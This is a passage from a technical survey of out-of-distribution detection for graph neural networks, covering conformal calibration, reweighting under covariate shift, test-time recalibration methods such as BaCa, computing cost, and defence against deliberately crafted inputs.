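The last column probably applies to GDDA. Flagging 5% of graphs at random would catch about 5 of the 100 from unknown classes, and the monitor catches four times as many. Reviewers would still examine about 25 graphs for each one they found from an unknown class.

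A better ranking helps only up to a point, because even if a detector caught all 100 unknown-class graphs and raised the same 495 false alarms, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2% for half the alarms to be correct while the monitor catches 21 of those graphs. AUROC and FPR95 are poor guides to performance at such a strict threshold.

GDDA's classifier mislabelled almost half of the known-class digits, so reviewing false alarms may still help find classification errors. A random sample of the same number of digits would contain about as many errors, unless the detection score also indicates where the classifier fails.

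### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within a budget α. It works with any detector:

1. The team sets aside n ID graphs that played no part in training the detector.
2. The detector gives each of these calibration graphs a detection score, S₁ to Sₙ.
3. It gives a new graph the detection score S and computes the p-value

   p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S) / (n + 1).

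4. It flags the new graph if p ≤ α.

If three of 99 calibration graphs have detection scores at or above the new graph's, then p = 4/100 = 0.04, and a detector with α = 0.05 flags the new graph. With only nine calibration graphs, p could never fall below 0.1, so the same detector would never raise an alarm.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the scores stays the same when they are reordered. *GraphCleaner* (2023), a paper on finding mislabelled examples in graph data, notes that this is a weaker condition than independence. If the new graph is ID and exchangeable with the 99 calibration graphs, its detection score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places trigger an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

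The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration graphs and no ties, the rate a team gets has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 graphs, it is about 0.7 points.

The detector must also not have been trained on the calibration graphs. Suppose training on them lowered their scores by 0.5 relative to other ID graphs. In the example with normal distributions, the threshold would then be about 1.145, and the false-alarm rate would be 13% instead of 5%. This problem could affect detectors based on diffusion likelihood, because Graber and colleagues' model gave its training complexes slightly higher likelihoods than similar complexes outside its training set.

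Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to whole graphs in *Conformal graph-level out-of-distribution detection with adaptive data augmentation*. Their method, CGOD, alters each graph's representation in several ways and combines the detection scores of the altered versions to reduce the influence of misleading information. It is trained on one set of ID graphs to produce versions that differ from one another but receive consistent scores. The calibration scores come from a separate set of ID graphs. They report that CGOD outperformed several competing methods on multiple real-world data sets.

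CGOD controls false alarms through its calibration step, which would work equally well with GDDA's energy or a diffusion likelihood. The combined score affects what share of OOD graphs the detector catches, which the guarantee does not cover. In Cai and colleagues' controlled tests, detectors set to accept 95% of ID nodes also accepted about 95% of nodes with shifted features or links. Conformal calibration would keep these detectors' false-alarm rate near 5%, but they would catch only about 5% of the shifted nodes.

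### Calibration data from the wrong domain

Covariate shift breaks exchangeability between the calibration graphs and new ones. For example, suppose detection scores are centred on 0 for calibration graphs from old domains and on 1 for known-class graphs from a new domain. A detector calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate would then flag 26% of the new graphs.

Whether the guarantee still holds after a shift depends on what counts as in-distribution (ID). If a team wants to flag every change of source, graphs from a new domain are OOD, and the guarantee still holds for graphs from the old domains. But if the detector should accept known classes from new domains, the guarantee fails for those graphs. All the test graphs in GDDA's task come from new domains, so calibrating on the training domains would give no guarantee for them.

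Calibrating across domains could help if the new domain resembles a random draw from the same pool as earlier ones. The team would randomly pick one known-class graph from each of several domains not used for training. These graphs' detection scores would then be exchangeable with the score of a known-class graph from the new domain. However, a 5% false-alarm budget requires at least 19 calibration domains. The coloured-digit data have only seven domains, and even if six were used for calibration, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/7, or about 14%.

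Fresh labels from the new domain are a more direct remedy. If 1% of its graphs belong to unknown classes, labeling 100 random graphs yields about 99 known-class graphs for calibration. In the example, this would raise the threshold to about 2.645 and avoid about 2,070 false alarms per 10,000 graphs. The share of unknown-class graphs caught would also fall from 91% to 64%, because the old threshold was too low for the new domain.

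### Reweighting by the density ratio

Without fresh labels, a team can try to make its old calibration graphs represent the new data. Weighted conformal prediction gives each graph x the weight

w(x) = density of x among ID graphs in deployment / density of x in the calibration data.

The p-value becomes

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration graphs with scores at or above S) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration graphs).

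Suppose 80 of 100 calibration molecules are small and 20 are large, but in deployment 20% are small and 80% are large. Small molecules get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and large ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. One small and two large calibration molecules have higher detection scores than a large test molecule. Without weights, p = 4/101 = 0.04, and the detector flags the test molecule at a 5% false-alarm budget. With weights, p = (4 + 0.25 + 8)/(4 + 100) = 0.12, and the detector accepts it.

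Weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and only the frequency of each kind of input has changed, but it reduces precision. A standard measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100²/325, so the 100 molecules are worth about 31 equally weighted ones.

The method fails for inputs outside the range of the calibration data. If all calibration digits are red or yellow, a cyan digit has zero density in the calibration data, so its weight is infinite and its p-value is 1. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, but only because the detector can never flag a cyan digit, whether it is a 6 or an 8.

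The problem begins well before the density reaches zero. A test graph's own weight w appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its p-value, so if the calibration weights sum to 100, the p-value is at least w/(w + 100). Once w exceeds about 5.3, this minimum is above 0.05, and no detection score can cause an alarm at that threshold. Adding calibration graphs raises the limit on w. Capping the weights also makes alarms possible again, but gives up the exact guarantee.

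Estimating the weights can also make unknown classes harder to detect. One common approach trains a classifier to distinguish calibration graphs from incoming ones. With equal numbers of each, a graph that the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being incoming gets the weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. The incoming graphs include unknown classes, and if the classifier assigns a graph of an unknown class a 99% probability, that graph gets a weight of 99 and a p-value of at least 0.50. The weighted detector therefore becomes less able to flag an unknown class as the classifier separates that class more clearly from the calibration graphs.

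### Calibration on linked nodes

Conformal calibration can work for the nodes of a graph even though they are not independent. According to Cai and colleagues, the guarantee can hold when the nodes of one graph are split at random into calibration and test sets, provided that the detector satisfies suitable permutation-invariance conditions. In effect, the numbering of the nodes must not affect the comparison.

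A payment monitor has no random split, because its calibration payments come from earlier periods than the payments it judges. New neighbours can also change the detection score of an ordinary account. Suppose GNNSafe gives ID nodes an energy of −4 and OOD nodes −1, and the team calibrates it on a network with only ID nodes and sets the threshold at −3.5. If half of an ordinary account's neighbours later belong to a new scam, one step of spreading with α = 0.5 raises the account's energy to

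0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −3.25.

The detector now flags the account, although the account's own features have not changed. An investigator might find the flag useful, but it is a false alarm if the task is to identify OOD accounts.

Links between accounts also make false alarms occur together. Suppose 50 ordinary accounts trade so closely that they always have the same detection score. A false-alarm probability of 5% for each account can then mean no false alarms 95% of the time and 50 at once the other 5%. The average rate stays within the limit, but a team that can review only a few accounts a day could not handle 50 alarms at once. Cai and colleagues list controlling false alarms under explicit ways of sampling graphs as an open problem.

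### Recalibration on incoming graphs

Some detectors adjust their detection scores using the graphs they receive in deployment. This is also called calibration, but its purpose is to rank graphs better, and it does not control the false-alarm rate. D2GO, a 2025 method, keeps two dictionaries of reference graphs, one for those that seem ID and one for those that seem OOD, and adjusts a new graph's score according to its similarity to each.

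BaCa develops this idea. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries*, leave the trained GNN fixed and process incoming graphs in batches:

1. The GNN's own detection scores divide the batch into provisional ID and OOD groups.
2. BaCa estimates graphons from each group. A graphon is a function that gives the probability of an edge between nodes at any two positions.
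3. It mixes pairs of graphons from the same group and generates artificial graphs from the results. If two graphons give a pair of positions edge probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, a mixture with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 gives 0.5.
4. The vectors of these graphs enter the ID or OOD dictionary, each of which has a fixed maximum length.
5. For each test graph, BaCa finds the most similar entries in both dictionaries and computes

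   new score = original score + β × (similarity to OOD entries − similarity to ID entries).

A small attention module computes the two similarities and learns how to weigh the entries. It trains during deployment, using the dictionaries as its labels. D2GO instead requires someone to set the balance between the two dictionaries manually.

The design is meant to keep graphs near the boundary between the groups, since those are the hardest to classify. However, the rule Hou and colleagues describe adds a graph to the OOD dictionary only if its detection score exceeds that of the entry closest to the boundary. If the new graph replaces that entry, the dictionary's entries will move away from the boundary over time.

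The next table gives AUROC on four pairs of data sets, with and without each dictionary.

| ID data and OOD data | Original score | ID dictionary only | OOD dictionary only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR and COX2 | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| PTC-MR and MUTAG | 77.6% | 84.7% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| AIDS and DHFR | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ENZYMES and PROTEINS | 63.1% | 66.3% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

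The average gain is 3.7 points, and more than half of it comes from the second pair. Over all ten pairs, BaCa averaged 85.3%, compared with 78.7% for GOOD-D and 76.9% for GOODAT, which, like BaCa, adapts to test graphs. In all ten, the OOD graphs come from a different data set, so the results do not show whether BaCa accepts graphs of known classes from new domains.

The mix of test graphs also favours the method. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration* (2025), a longer version of the paper, specifies equal numbers of ID and OOD graphs. With the normal distributions from the earlier example and a threshold of 1.645, 93% of the provisional OOD group would actually be OOD. If only 1% of incoming graphs were OOD, the figure would fall to 11%. If a covariate shift also raised all detection scores by 1, it would fall to 3%, so the OOD dictionary would mostly describe known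 classes from the new domain, and the detector would learn to reject graphs it should accept.

The opposite mistake can make it accept what it should flag. Suppose the first payments of a new scam have detection scores of 1.5, just under the threshold, and BaCa adds graphs based on them to the ID dictionary. A later payment in the same scam has an original score of 1.9, which would have caused an alarm. But its similarity is now 0.9 to the ID entries and 0.2 to the OOD entries. With β = 0.5, its new score is

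1.9 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.9) = 1.55,

and the detector accepts it.

In the published tests, such errors did not outweigh the benefits. On the PTC-MR and MUTAG pair, AUROC stayed above that of the original score during the first 200 rounds of updating. But that test had many OOD graphs from the start, whereas a new scam might begin with a handful of payments. *From Subtle to Significant*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of detector, says that most such methods process test graphs in a single pass, so they cannot progressively correct their errors. More passes could help when the original scores are mostly right, but without confirmed labels they could also reinforce a mistake.

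Updating the dictionaries also changes the meaning of the threshold, so a detection score of 1.6 may correspond to a different false-alarm rate this week than it did last week, even though the GNN has not changed. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing thresholds after each update to the scoring rule. BaCa's results include only AUROC, which does not measure how much the false-alarm rate would drift. A team could measure the drift by keeping a fixed set of confirmed ID graphs outside the dictionaries and scoring it after every update.

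### Running cost

A monitor must also be fast enough for its setting. BaCa adds little computation. Comparing a graph's vector of length d with l dictionary entries takes about d × l multiplications, or 100,000 when d is 100 and l is 1,000. Conformal calibration needs only a lookup in a sorted list, although CGOD must score several versions of each graph.

Diffusion-based scoring takes much longer because generating a graph from noise can take hundreds or thousands of steps, as Shen and colleagues note. GDSS took 31 seconds to generate 128 small graphs, or about 0.24 seconds per graph. At that rate, scoring a million molecules with one reconstruction each would take 67 hours. Gavrilev and Burnaev's method makes 12 reconstructions per node, so scoring the 203,769 transactions in the Elliptic data would take about a week. These estimates assume the same hardware and the full number of steps,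 but a reconstruction that starts from a lightly noised graph needs fewer.

The delay for a single input can matter more than the average. A payment system may have to approve or reject a transaction while the customer waits, whereas molecular screening can run overnight. The 0.24-second average depends on processing 128 graphs at once, and the steps for each graph must run in sequence, so a payment processed alone could take much longer.

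Teams can avoid most of this computing time by doing the diffusion work before deployment, as GDDA does with its training examples and PGR-MOOD with its prototypes. PGR-MOOD also used the least memory in Shen and colleagues' tests, because it loads only the prototypes and no neural network. Teams could also run a fast detector on every input and use the diffusion model only on the tenth that the detector ranks as most likely to be OOD. This would cut the 67 hours to about 7, but the diffusion model could not catch any OOD molecule outside that tenth.

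### Deliberately crafted inputs

Unlike the shifts described so far, changes in fraudsters' payments may be deliberate attempts to evade the monitor. Small changes to a graph's links can make a GNN misclassify it. The altered graph may still resemble the training data, so a detector that looks for large departures from that data can miss it.

Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a detector for adversarial attacks. They train a second GNN to distinguish ordinary graphs from copies altered with random noise, and use its output as the detection score. Conformal calibration on ordinary graphs then controls false alarms even if the altered copies are unrealistic, which is useful because real attacks are hard to collect and keep changing. Unrealistic copies can still reduce the share of attacks that the detector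 catches, and random noise may be a poor substitute for changes that someone has chosen to avoid detection.

The method also assumes that ordinary graphs come independently from one fixed distribution, so a new domain would cause extra false alarms. The paper's p-value formula does not count the test graph, so a graph with a higher detection score than every calibration graph gets a p-value of 0 and causes an alarm at any budget. With 99 calibration graphs, this happens to 1% of ordinary graphs even if the budget is 0.1%.

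A classifier that resists attacks may still have an OOD detector that is easy to evade. In their controlled tests, Cai and colleagues use shifts that follow fixed rules and do not search for changes that would lower a particular detector's score. Their survey mentions DMGNN, a defence against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. DMGNN looks for features of the trigger, a narrower task than detecting unknown classes.

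Conformal calibration does not guarantee protection against deliberate evasion, because its guarantee covers only ordinary in-distribution inputs. Updating a detector on incoming data may create another weakness, since an attacker who submits many inputs could influence the references the detector uses for later ones. A team that expects evasion should test its detector against changes designed to defeat it and keep its calibration graphs where incoming data cannot alter them.
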